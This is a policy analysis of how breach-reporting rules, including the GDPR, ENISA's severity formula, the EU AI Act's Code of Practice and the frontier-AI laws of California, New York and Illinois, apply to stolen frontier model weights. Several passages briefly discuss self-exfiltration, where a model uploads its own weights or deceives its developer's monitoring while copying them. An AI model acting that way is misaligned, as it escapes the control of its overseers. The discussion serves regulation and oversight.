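The GDPR covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A weight file contains billions of numbers and no readable names, but the passages that models memorise can include names, addresses or medical details. European regulators disagree about whether this makes the file itself personal data.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model contains no personal data. Training cuts text into fragments and adjusts weights that reflect how the fragments relate to one another, so no sentence about a person survives intact in the file. When the model produces a name and an address, it generates them anew, and a match with a real person may be a coincidence. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but thought such attacks could take too much effort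 to count as a realistic means of identifying anyone. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, though the GDPR still applies to training and to a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB rejected the general rule that models trained on personal data are anonymous. Some may be, but a regulator has to check each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, either directly from the model or by querying it. The regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB also wants developers to consider people who were never meant to have access to the model, such as thieves.

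Theft weakens Hamburg's argument in particular. Whether extraction takes disproportionate effort depends on who is trying. Nasr's team recovered text from ChatGPT cheaply through the public service, and a thief with the complete weights has more to work with. Under European case law, legal prohibitions can also make identification unlikely, but they won't deter someone who has already broken the law to get the file. The point about coincidence is stronger for a common name alone than for a fifty-word passage that exactly matches a web page.

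The EU's highest court does not seem to have ruled on weights. Its closest decision is *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025, in which an EU banking agency had replaced people's names with codes before sending their comments to a consultancy. The court held that the same comments can be personal data for the organisation that has the key to the codes, but not necessarily for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. Lewis Silkin reports that the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation follow the same approach.

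By analogy, weights could be personal data for a developer that can compare the model's answers with the training text, but not for someone who has no way to identify a real person from them. This distinction would help the developer very little after a theft, because memorised text often includes people's names, so the thief needs no key to identify them. The duty to report also falls on the developer, which can make that comparison.

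Two copyright cases from November 2025 show how much the answer can depend on what a model memorised. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models could reproduce song lyrics almost word for word, and it treated the lyrics as present in the weights. A London court found that Stability AI's image model did not store the photographs used to train it and so was not an infringing copy. Both were first-instance decisions, and copyright law uses a different test from the GDPR. Still, the Munich reasoning is hard to reconcile with the claim that weights can never contain their training text.

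The governments' draft, from the Council of the EU, also leans against Hamburg's view, because it accepts that models may retain personal data. A developer that finds memorised health data or other sensitive information would have to erase it. If erasing it would mean re-engineering the model, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. These passages are in the draft's recitals, which explain a law but don't impose duties themselves, and the final text may differ.

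A developer is therefore safest assuming that its weights may contain personal data until tests suggest otherwise. Such tests can take weeks. In European practice, the 72-hour notification period starts when a company is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, which may be long after it knows that the weights were stolen. If the tests found no personal data, the period would never start for the weights, however dangerous the model was.

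An intruder rarely takes only the weights, though. If they also copied staff files or customers' chats, the developer also has an ordinary data breach to report, and the data protection authority may be the first public body to learn of the incident.

### Scoring a stolen model with ENISA's formula

ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity of personal data* (2013), a working document from the EU's cybersecurity agency, turns the seriousness of a breach into a number. Experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities developed the method with the agency before the GDPR existed, and it is not binding. The formula is

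SE = DPC × EI + CB

SE is the severity, and DPC, the data processing context, is a score from 1 to 4. The starting score is 1 for simple data such as contact details, 2 for behavioural data such as location, 3 for financial data and 4 for sensitive data such as health records. The company then adjusts the score to the circumstances. A list of names and telephone numbers gets 1 if it comes from a supermarket, 2 if it comes from a seller of luxury cars, 3 if it comes from a pharmacy for people with diabetes, and 4 if the people on it work undercover for the police.

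EI, the ease of identification, is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A common full name alone scores 0.25 in a whole country, while a name with a date of birth and an email address scores 1. CB, the circumstances of the breach, adds as much as 0.5 each for loss of confidentiality, integrity (the data was altered) and availability (the data can't be accessed), plus 0.5 for malicious intent. A total below 2 is Low, from 2 to below 3 is Medium, from 3 to below 4 is High, and 4 or more is Very High.

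Suppose an unknown intruder copies the full weights of a frontier model. The developer tests the model and finds that it has memorised the names, telephone numbers and email addresses of strangers. These are simple data, so DPC is 1, and they identify people directly, so EI is 1. The developer can't tell how many people will get the file, which adds 0.5 for confidentiality. The original file is unaltered and still available, so integrity and availability add nothing. The intruder's intent adds 0.5. The severity is 1 × 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, the lowest score that counts as Medium.

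For comparison, in October 2020 an extortionist began publishing therapy notes stolen from Vastaamo, a Finnish company that ran psychotherapy clinics, and demanded money from individual patients. The files covered about 33,000 people. Health data gives a DPC of 4, the names and identity numbers give an EI of 1, and the circumstances again add 1, so the severity is 5. The table also shows how the result for the weights changes with the text the model has memorised.

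| What the thief can read | DPC | EI | Confidentiality | Intent | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: scraps that almost nobody could link to a person | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Low |
| Weights: names with telephone numbers and email addresses | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Medium |
| Weights: named users' habits over a month | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | High |
| Weights: one named patient's diagnosis | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | Very High |
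| Vastaamo's therapy notes | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | Very High |

When data types are mixed, ENISA uses the highest result, so one memorised diagnosis raises the theft from Medium to the same score as Vastaamo. The calculation does not include the model's abilities. A model with Astra's hacking ability that had memorised only telephone numbers would score 2, compared with 5 for an outdated model that had memorised a single medical note.

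Knowing the thief can lower the score. ENISA adds only 0.25 for confidentiality if the data went to known recipients. If the developer established that one foreign intelligence agency had the only stolen copy, the severity in the second row would fall from 2 to 1.75, which is Low. The reduction makes sense for an email sent by mistake to three colleagues, who can delete it, but not for theft by an intelligence agency, which is one of the most capable holders a stolen model could have.

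ENISA warned that a general method can't cover every special case and told companies and authorities to take particular care with breaches the method doesn't suit. As its designers intended, the formula estimates the possible impact on individuals of a breach of their data.

ENISA's way of scoring passwords comes closer to what weights need. It has no separate category for passwords and scores them by what they unlock. The password to an online music shop gets a DPC of 1, and one that lets a thief transfer money from a bank account gets 4. The value of weights also depends on what somebody can do with them, so the same approach would score a stolen model by its abilities. But a stolen model can harm people who have no connection with it, while a stolen banking password mostly threatens the owner of the account.

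### Where the fit fails

The first difficulty is counting the people affected. HIPAA's threshold of 500 people and ENISA's extra warning flag for more than 100 both assume that someone can count them, as Vastaamo could count its patients. For stolen weights, the number of people found in the memorised text depends on how hard the developer looks. If its staff found 400 people in the first week and 700 after a month, a rule with a threshold of 500 would put the same theft in two different tiers. The count also would not measure how many hospitals a thief could attack with the model.

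The victims are also harder to find. A stolen patient register normally includes the addresses the clinic needs to warn its patients. The developer of a stolen model can write to its customers, but it doesn't know whom the thief will attack, and the thief may not have decided yet. The GDPR partly addresses this problem by allowing a company to make a public announcement when contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. That would also work for a stolen model, although a thief who believed he was unnoticed would learn that the developer had discovered the theft.

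A warning is most useful when its recipient can act on it. Vastaamo's patients could report the blackmail to the police, refuse to pay and ask credit agencies to block new loans in their names. They couldn't make the notes private again, so even a rule designed for them offered limited help. After a theft of weights, the people best placed to act are hospital security teams, software companies and cloud providers that might be renting chips to the thief. The GDPR doesn't include them among the people to be notified, because their own data wasn't stolen.

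The data protection authority is also an odd recipient for a report of stolen weights. It can order a company to inform people and fine it for poor security, but it has neither the staff nor the powers to search for a stolen model. The Council wants every member state to set up a national entry point for incident reports under different EU laws, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The entry point could pass a report about weights to a cybersecurity agency, but only if a law required the developer to send one.

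The least suitable assumption is that a breach harms only the people whose data was taken. Article 33 of the GDPR could be read a little more broadly, because it refers to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons", which could include a patient whose hospital criminals attack with a stolen model. A determined regulator might use this to demand a report. But the article applies only to breaches of personal data, so the duty to report the theft of a dangerous model would depend on whether the model had memorized personal data, such as someone's telephone number.

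### Medical records can't be recalled either

Data protection rules have dealt with permanent losses from the start, so the permanence of a weight theft does not make them a bad fit. Nobody can recall Vastaamo's leaked therapy notes, and people cannot change their genetic data after it leaks. ENISA's highest level explicitly covers consequences that may be irreversible, and the EDPB (2023) guidelines on breaches treat damage as likely whenever health, genetic or similarly sensitive data is involved, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out.

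Leaked medical data can stay harmful for longer than stolen model weights. A diagnosis can embarrass someone or make them lose a job thirty years later, and a genome remains accurate for life. A stolen model may lose its advantage over open models within months. A grade based only on whether the lost item can be recovered would be the same for both, while one based on how long the item stays sensitive would usually be higher for the medical records.

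A leak of genetic data can also harm people who aren't in the file. In 2023 attackers used recycled passwords to enter about 14,000 accounts at the DNA-testing company 23andMe. Through a feature that matches customers with their relatives, they reached information about 6.9 million people. A leaked genome also reveals something about relatives who never took a test. But this harm follows family ties, so a company could in principle work out who is at risk. A thief with a stolen model could harm anyone who uses flawed software or answers a scam call, and no similar ties connect these people.

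A stolen medical file gives its holder power over the people it describes, while a stolen model gives its holder abilities he can use against anyone. Some thefts of weights might still cause less suffering than Vastaamo's patients went through, for example if an open model could already do everything the stolen one could.

### Which parts are worth borrowing?

The GDPR's most useful feature for this purpose is that a company has to report a risk even before anyone has been harmed. A developer could do the same on the first day of a theft. HIPAA also requires a company to report by default, unless it can show that the probability of a compromise is low. For weights, it would make sense to copy this default or the GDPR's current one, rather than the higher threshold that the Council supports. The main argument for a higher threshold is that it saves work, and European authorities do receive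 several hundred reports of data breaches a day. But suspected thefts of frontier weights are rare enough that a few false alarms would add little work.

Staged reporting would also suit weights. Under the GDPR, a company that doesn't know everything within 72 hours can send what it has and supply the rest in phases. Notion's three accounts of its loss show why the later phases matter. A report due 72 hours after Fireworks' first warning would have mentioned only synthetic test data. One due after 96 hours would have fallen on the day the account changed, still two days before the final list. A duty to correct the first report would have helped more than the extra day.

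A first report about weights could be just as short. The developer would need to give contact details and say which model was on the affected servers and whether there are signs of copying. It could report the thief's identity and the results of memorisation tests later. The rule for processors would also help, because developers often keep weights on a cloud company's machines, and the cloud company may notice an intruder first.

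The duty to document unreported breaches would also help investigate thefts that are discovered late. If an intruder reaches the weight server in March and leaves no sign of copying, the breach may look harmless until somebody offers the model for sale in June. A record from March could let investigators connect the two events even if the logs no longer existed.

Finally, the rules give some relief for encrypted data. Under HIPAA, a company doesn't have to notify anyone if the stolen records were properly encrypted and the key is safe, because the rule covers only unsecured data. Under the GDPR, encryption removes the duty to tell the people affected, and it may remove the duty to tell the authority if it makes any risk unlikely. ENISA leaves the score unchanged and adds a flag marking the data as unintelligible, so the authority can see both how bad the loss would be if somebody broke the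 encryption and why it may not be bad now.

For weights, ENISA's version seems best. Suppose a burglar takes a backup drive holding an encrypted frontier model. If the key was in a separate system and the logs show no unusual access, the burglar has a file he can't run, and there is no reason to warn the country's hospitals. A short report to the authorities would still be sensible in case he gets the key later. The relief should also depend on where the intruder was. A model has to be decrypted before it can run in the usual way, so encrypting the backup drive offers no protection against someone who copied the weights from the memory of a working server.

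In one respect, encryption protects weights better than medical records, because the key probably doesn't have to stay secret for as long. A leaked medical record could harm the patient or her family for many decades. A model's key mainly has to stay secret until open models match it in every dangerous skill, which will probably happen much sooner. A thief who obtained the key after that would gain a model no better than one he could download, along with any private text it had memorised.

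## What do AI laws and codes require when weights are stolen?

Data protection law covers the theft of a model only if the thief also gets personal data. Some newer AI laws and codes explicitly mention model weights. After one theft, a large developer might have to comply with a European code and the laws of three American states. The European code may require a report within five days, but the state laws don't require one until the theft has injured or killed somebody.

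### What is a serious incident in the EU?

The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these companies to give their models adequate cybersecurity protection. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, and to national authorities where appropriate.

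The Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

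All of these are actual harms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that this is unusual in a law built around risk, because legislators defined a serious incident by actual rather than possible outcomes. A silent theft may have caused none of these harms on the first day. A developer could argue that losing sole control of a model worth billions is serious harm to property, but a regulator could answer that the developer still has its file. The definition also refers to an AI system, and copying a weight file doesn't necessarily make any system malfunction.

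### Four deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act does not set these companies a reporting deadline in days, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code for models with systemic risk. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement in the incident led to.

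| Result | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | Within 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The duty also applies if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the result.

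A company has twice as long to report a death as a breach, so the deadlines aren't ordered by severity. This may be because an intruder may still be inside the network, or an outage may still be spreading, while it can take time to establish whether a model contributed to a death.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved and the company's response. The company notes anything it doesn't know yet. The report also includes any action the company recommends to the authorities. After a theft, this may be the most useful entry, because the company could ask the AI Office to warn hospitals and software companies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), the Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025.

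### When is a theft "resolved"?

After the first report, the company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the causes.

Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" mean that a theft can count as resolved while the thief still has the model. Otherwise, most thefts could never be resolved, and the developer would have to send updates every four weeks indefinitely.

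Suppose a developer learns of a theft on 1 March and reports it on 6 March. It sends updates on 3 April and 1 May. By 15 May it has shut out the intruder, replaced the model and warned its customers, so it considers the incident resolved. The final report is due by 14 July. If the thief offers the model for sale in August, it is unclear whether the developer has to report again, though the AI Office could treat the sale as a new incident.

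The definition therefore fits two of the recovery clocks described earlier, those for cleaning up and for replacing the model. It doesn't require anyone to account for the stolen copies, and the exposure window may still be open when the final report arrives. The company must keep its records for at least five years, which would help investigators if a copy reappeared.

### Does the five-day deadline cover an outside thief?

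*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the exfiltration of weights under the five-day deadline without conditions. But under the Code, the deadline applies only if the involvement of the company's model "(directly or indirectly) led to" the breach.

If a model working as a programming agent uploads its own weights to a rented server, its involvement clearly led to the breach. If a spy logs in with an employee's stolen password and copies the weights, the model's only involvement is that it was stolen.

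Other parts of the text support a narrow reading that excludes theft by a spy. The final report must describe the model's outputs that led to the incident, but a file copied from a storage server may have produced no outputs. Under the AI Act's recitals, the reporting duty arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Code also gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording, and the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the listed harms. But that last argument would also exclude self-exfiltration that harmed nobody, which would leave the mention of weights with very little effect.

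The broad reading relies mostly on the Code's glossary, which defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The brackets around "self" would be strange if the drafters had meant only models that copy themselves. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that an outsider might trick the developer's own AI agent into sending out the weights, so the wording makes some sense under either reading. But the signatories also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and the Code lists vulnerability to theft as a source of that risk.

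The drafters seem to have intended the broad reading, though their wording seems to fit the narrow one better. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) doesn't settle which is right, because it covers high-risk AI systems and not the separate duty for general-purpose models. A cautious developer would report the spy within five days, since a short first report takes little effort and, under the Code, isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

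A developer that chose the narrow reading might still have to tell the AI Office about the theft by a slower route. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. A theft would usually do so, because the case for releasing a closed model depends partly on filters and monitoring that the stolen copy lacks. But the signatory only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days to send it. If somebody steals the model before release, there may be no Model Report to update.

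### An exemption that depends on open models

The Code also commits companies to protect their weights against theft. A model is exempt from this commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little from a model worse than a free one. The exemption doesn't remove the duty to report incidents.

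Whether a company qualifies for the exemption can depend on how it compares the models. A closed model could be slightly weaker overall than the open model Kimi K3, which lagged in hacking, but much better at breaking into browsers. The Code doesn't specify whether such a model is "inferior". Its purpose suggests a company should claim the exemption only if the open model is better in every dangerous skill.

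The exemption requires only that an open model's weights be "publicly available for download", not that its developer chose to publish them. If an employee leaked a frontier model, other companies with weaker closed models could argue that they no longer had to protect those models. The developer of the leaked model could argue the same about its own weights, because its duty to protect them lasts only until they are publicly available. The AI Office might reject both arguments, but it would have to rely on the Code's purpose rather than its wording.

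### California waits for an injury

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, gives the four kinds of incident:

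- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

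The first heading covers a theft that leads to even one injury, such as a broken arm, but not one that only costs people their savings. The second heading covers financial losses, but only when they result from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A gang that used a stolen model as a tool and supervised each fraud itself would probably fall outside both headings, however much it stole.

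SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover every dangerous theft. If a developer learned that a terrorist group had copied its model and planned to use it the following week, it would presumably call the police at once, but SB 53 would not require the call because nobody had been hurt yet.

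Self-exfiltration can trigger a report earlier than theft by a person. If a model deceived the company's monitoring while copying its own weights, the developer might have to report under the fourth heading even if no one was injured, whereas the developer could wait if a human thief took the same file. The narrow reading of the European Code produces a similar difference.

The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to cover what a stolen model can do, whether the copy is complete or who has it. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

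From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary that names no companies. The summary does not have to include a theft that injured nobody, so a first summary that listed no stolen weights would be weak evidence that none had been stolen.

SB 53 imposes some duties before anyone is hurt. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. A developer that promised in its framework to tell the government about every suspected theft would therefore have a legal reason to do so. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the penalty for a violation is at most $1 million.

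The best-known leak so far, of LLaMA, would also fall outside these rules because the model took too little computing power to train. The largest leaked version had 65 billion weights and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. At a common estimate of six operations per weight for each token, its training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly one eighteenth of the European threshold and less than one hundredth of California's. Current frontier models take far more computing power to train, but developers are learning to get more ability out of each operation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

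### New York gave up the earlier trigger

New York's legislature originally chose a different test. The State Senate's 2025 bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, defined a safety incident as one that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The compromise or release of model weights could qualify, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. A developer might therefore have had to report a theft before anybody was hurt.

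New York Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's, and she signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her proposal had given companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only when one had definitely taken place. The legislators secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The rewritten act became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

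The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, but, as in California, only when the event "results in death or bodily injury". The amended text keeps the faster deadline but no longer includes the trigger that could have covered a theft before it caused such harm.

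The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. This new wording on belief covers a reasonable belief that somebody has already been hurt because of a theft, but not a well-founded fear that somebody will be. The 24-hour rule has the same limit as California's.

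Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so an unreleased model kept entirely in another state may fall outside it.

Some summaries mix up the two versions of New York's law. Gluck's comparison, for example, says New York requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, but that test was in the repealed text. A developer relying on that comparison could think a silent theft was reportable when it wasn't.

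Illinois has followed the same model. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same wording on weights, including the condition of death or injury. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable but omits that condition. A developer must tell both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred. The laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, so a company can't avoid them by moving elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

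### What about federal law?

All three states allow developers to meet their reporting duties through a federal law or rule that is at least as strict, but no such law or rule appears to be in force yet. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm article from spring 2026, describes the state's act as in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. If Congress passed one, its definition of an incident would matter more than its deadline, as the dates below show.

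Two broader federal regimes could still apply. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires a company listed on an American stock exchange to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to investors. The company can delay if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The disclosure is public, so the thief can read it. The rule does not cover privately held developers. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would require a developer to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. That duty depends on a final rule, which CISA had postponed to May 2026, and on whether the rule counts the developer as part of critical infrastructure.

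### Three events compared

Suppose each event below happens in 2027 to a developer that has signed the European Code. The model is already on sale in the EU and all three states, and is large enough for every law to apply. In the first case, an intruder copies the weights and nobody knows of any harm. In the second, an employee posts them on a file-sharing network, again with no known harm. In the third, criminals use a stolen copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies.

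| Regime | Silent theft | Public leak | Theft followed by a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act without the Code | Probably no report | Probably no report | Report without undue delay |
| EU Code | Report within 5 days on the broad reading, then four-weekly updates and a final report; otherwise only an updated Model Report | The same as for a silent theft | The same for the theft, and a report within 10 days of learning of the model's role in the death |
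| California SB 53 | No report | No report | Report within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | No report | No report | Report within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that the theft led to the death; 24 hours if more are imminent |
| Illinois SB 315 | No report | No report | Report to two authorities within 72 hours of a reasonable belief; 24 hours to a suitable authority if more are imminent |
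| SEC rule, for listed companies | Public disclosure within 4 business days if the company finds the theft material | The same | The same, though the death may change the company's view of what is material |

The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline could apply separately to any of these events if personal data was also lost. A leak will usually become public anyway, so the lack of a duty to report it matters less than after a silent theft, which only the developer and the thief may know about.

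None of the four AI regimes requires the developer to warn the hospital. The developer reports to government bodies, which must then decide whether to tell anyone else. Only the European Code mentions steps that others could take, which the developer can recommend to the authorities.

An example with dates shows how much the trigger matters. Suppose attackers steal the weights on 1 March 2027 and the developer discovers the theft on 10 April. The patient dies on 1 June. On 20 July, police tell the developer that the attackers used its stolen model.

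| Rule | Report due | Days after the developer discovered the theft |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, broad reading | 15 April | 5 |
| New York and Illinois | 23 July | 104 |
| EU Code, narrow reading | 30 July | 111 |
| California | 4 August | 116 |

If the exposure window lasted 120 days from the theft, it closed on 29 June. Only a report required under the broad reading of the Code would have arrived before then, or before the patient died. New York's shorter deadline, which legislators there fought over, makes the report due 12 days earlier than California's does, but waiting for the injury delays it by more than three months.

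### Is it sensible to wait for harm?

Engineers will rarely dispute whether someone has died, though they may disagree about whether a stolen model threatens the public. A company can therefore write the state laws' condition, a death, into its procedures without first deciding how capable the model is or what the thief intends.

The condition also keeps the number of reports down. Without it, "unauthorized access" to weights could include an engineer opening a folder the day after her permission expired. A large developer might have many such events in a year, and officials would have to find the rare theft among the reports. Each report also describes a weakness in a company's defences, so a state office that collects them becomes a target itself. California's law accounts for part of this problem by requiring officials to consider the developer's cybersecurity before they pass a report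 on.

To trigger reporting, the weight theft must *result in* the injury, and that link can be hard to show. Suppose a ransomware attack closes an emergency department, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital. The criminals may have used the stolen model to write part of their software and ordinary tools for the rest. The developer has no logs from the stolen copy, so it may never learn that its model was used unless the police find the criminals' server. A company that would rather not report also has little reason to look.

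The condition also conflicts with the law's stated purpose. In SB 53, California's legislature wrote that reporting should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen model in the hands of a criminal group is an emerging risk from the first day. A report made after someone has died comes too late to help that person, though it can help investigators and may prevent further deaths.

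The three state laws list access, modification and exfiltration in one phrase and attach the same condition to all of them. Legislators could keep the condition for mere access to the weights, which may be frequent and is often harmless, to limit the number of reports. They could drop it for exfiltration, since suspected thefts of frontier weights are so rare that this would add few reports. The laws would then cover a silent theft without requiring reports of harmless access.

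## How do other scales grade a danger before harm occurs?

The American state laws apply only after an injury, and most AI incident scales similarly rate damage that has already happened. People who guard radioactive sources, dangerous germs and state secrets grade the lost item itself. It helps to compare these systems on one case, in which an intruder has copied the complete weights of a frontier model and the developer, who found out this morning, knows of no victim.

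### Rating incidents from public reports

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each of its incidents on five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in 13 categories such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. A language model reads the reports and assigns the levels. Ten of the categories come from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

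The tracker's underlying data is more detailed, with three ratings from 0 to 5 for each incident in each of ten categories. The direct rating covers harm the incident itself caused, the indirect rating covers secondary harm, and the inferred rating covers further harm that the language model deduced from the reports. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents. It treats 0 as no recorded harm, but the tracker's own description puts incidents with no reported harm under Negligible, so the lowest ratings are hard to tell apart.

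The fresh theft might not get a rating. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database calls an alleged harm or near-harm an "incident" and a potential harm an "issue", and the tracker rates incidents. If the theft counted as an incident, its direct ratings would probably be 0 or 1. Its inferred ratings could be higher, but it is unclear whether they cover harm that hasn't happened yet.

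The rating method makes this less likely. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a language model that first lists the reported harms, then rates them in a separate step without the commentary from the original reports. Mylius had found that such commentary caused errors. After a theft, though, the commentary might include an expert's warning about what the thief could do, which is the most important information available.

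An older set of CSET levels, still on the website of the AI Incident Database, includes harm that "nearly occurred". That phrase suits a self-driving car that stops a metre from a pedestrian, because the danger is then over. It doesn't suit a theft of model weights, which can still lead to harm afterwards.

Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The tracker's team now says the tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the team hasn't yet published the study.

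### Five levels with numbers attached

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a similar scale to assess future risks. In three rounds, they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. After each round, the experts saw the others' anonymous answers and could change their own. The scale covers ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

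| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained one of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
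| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy |

Six experts tried the scale first, thinking aloud as they used it. Based on their comments, the team raised the lowest Catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, which left a loss of $50 billion without a level. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the same level may not be equally severe in different areas. A permanent global dictatorship, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

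The theft is Minor if the developer of the stolen model counts only the $50,000 it has spent on investigators, but Severe if it may also count the $2 billion it spent developing the model.

The experts spread 100 percentage points over all five levels rather than picking one, which suits a theft whose consequences nobody knows yet. Suppose an official gives a new theft 40% for Negligible, 25% for Minor, 20% for Substantial, 12% for Severe and 3% for Catastrophic. With the levels numbered 1 to 5, the average is about 2.1, close to Minor. An official who reported only that average would leave out the 3% chance of catastrophe, which is the main reason to act quickly.

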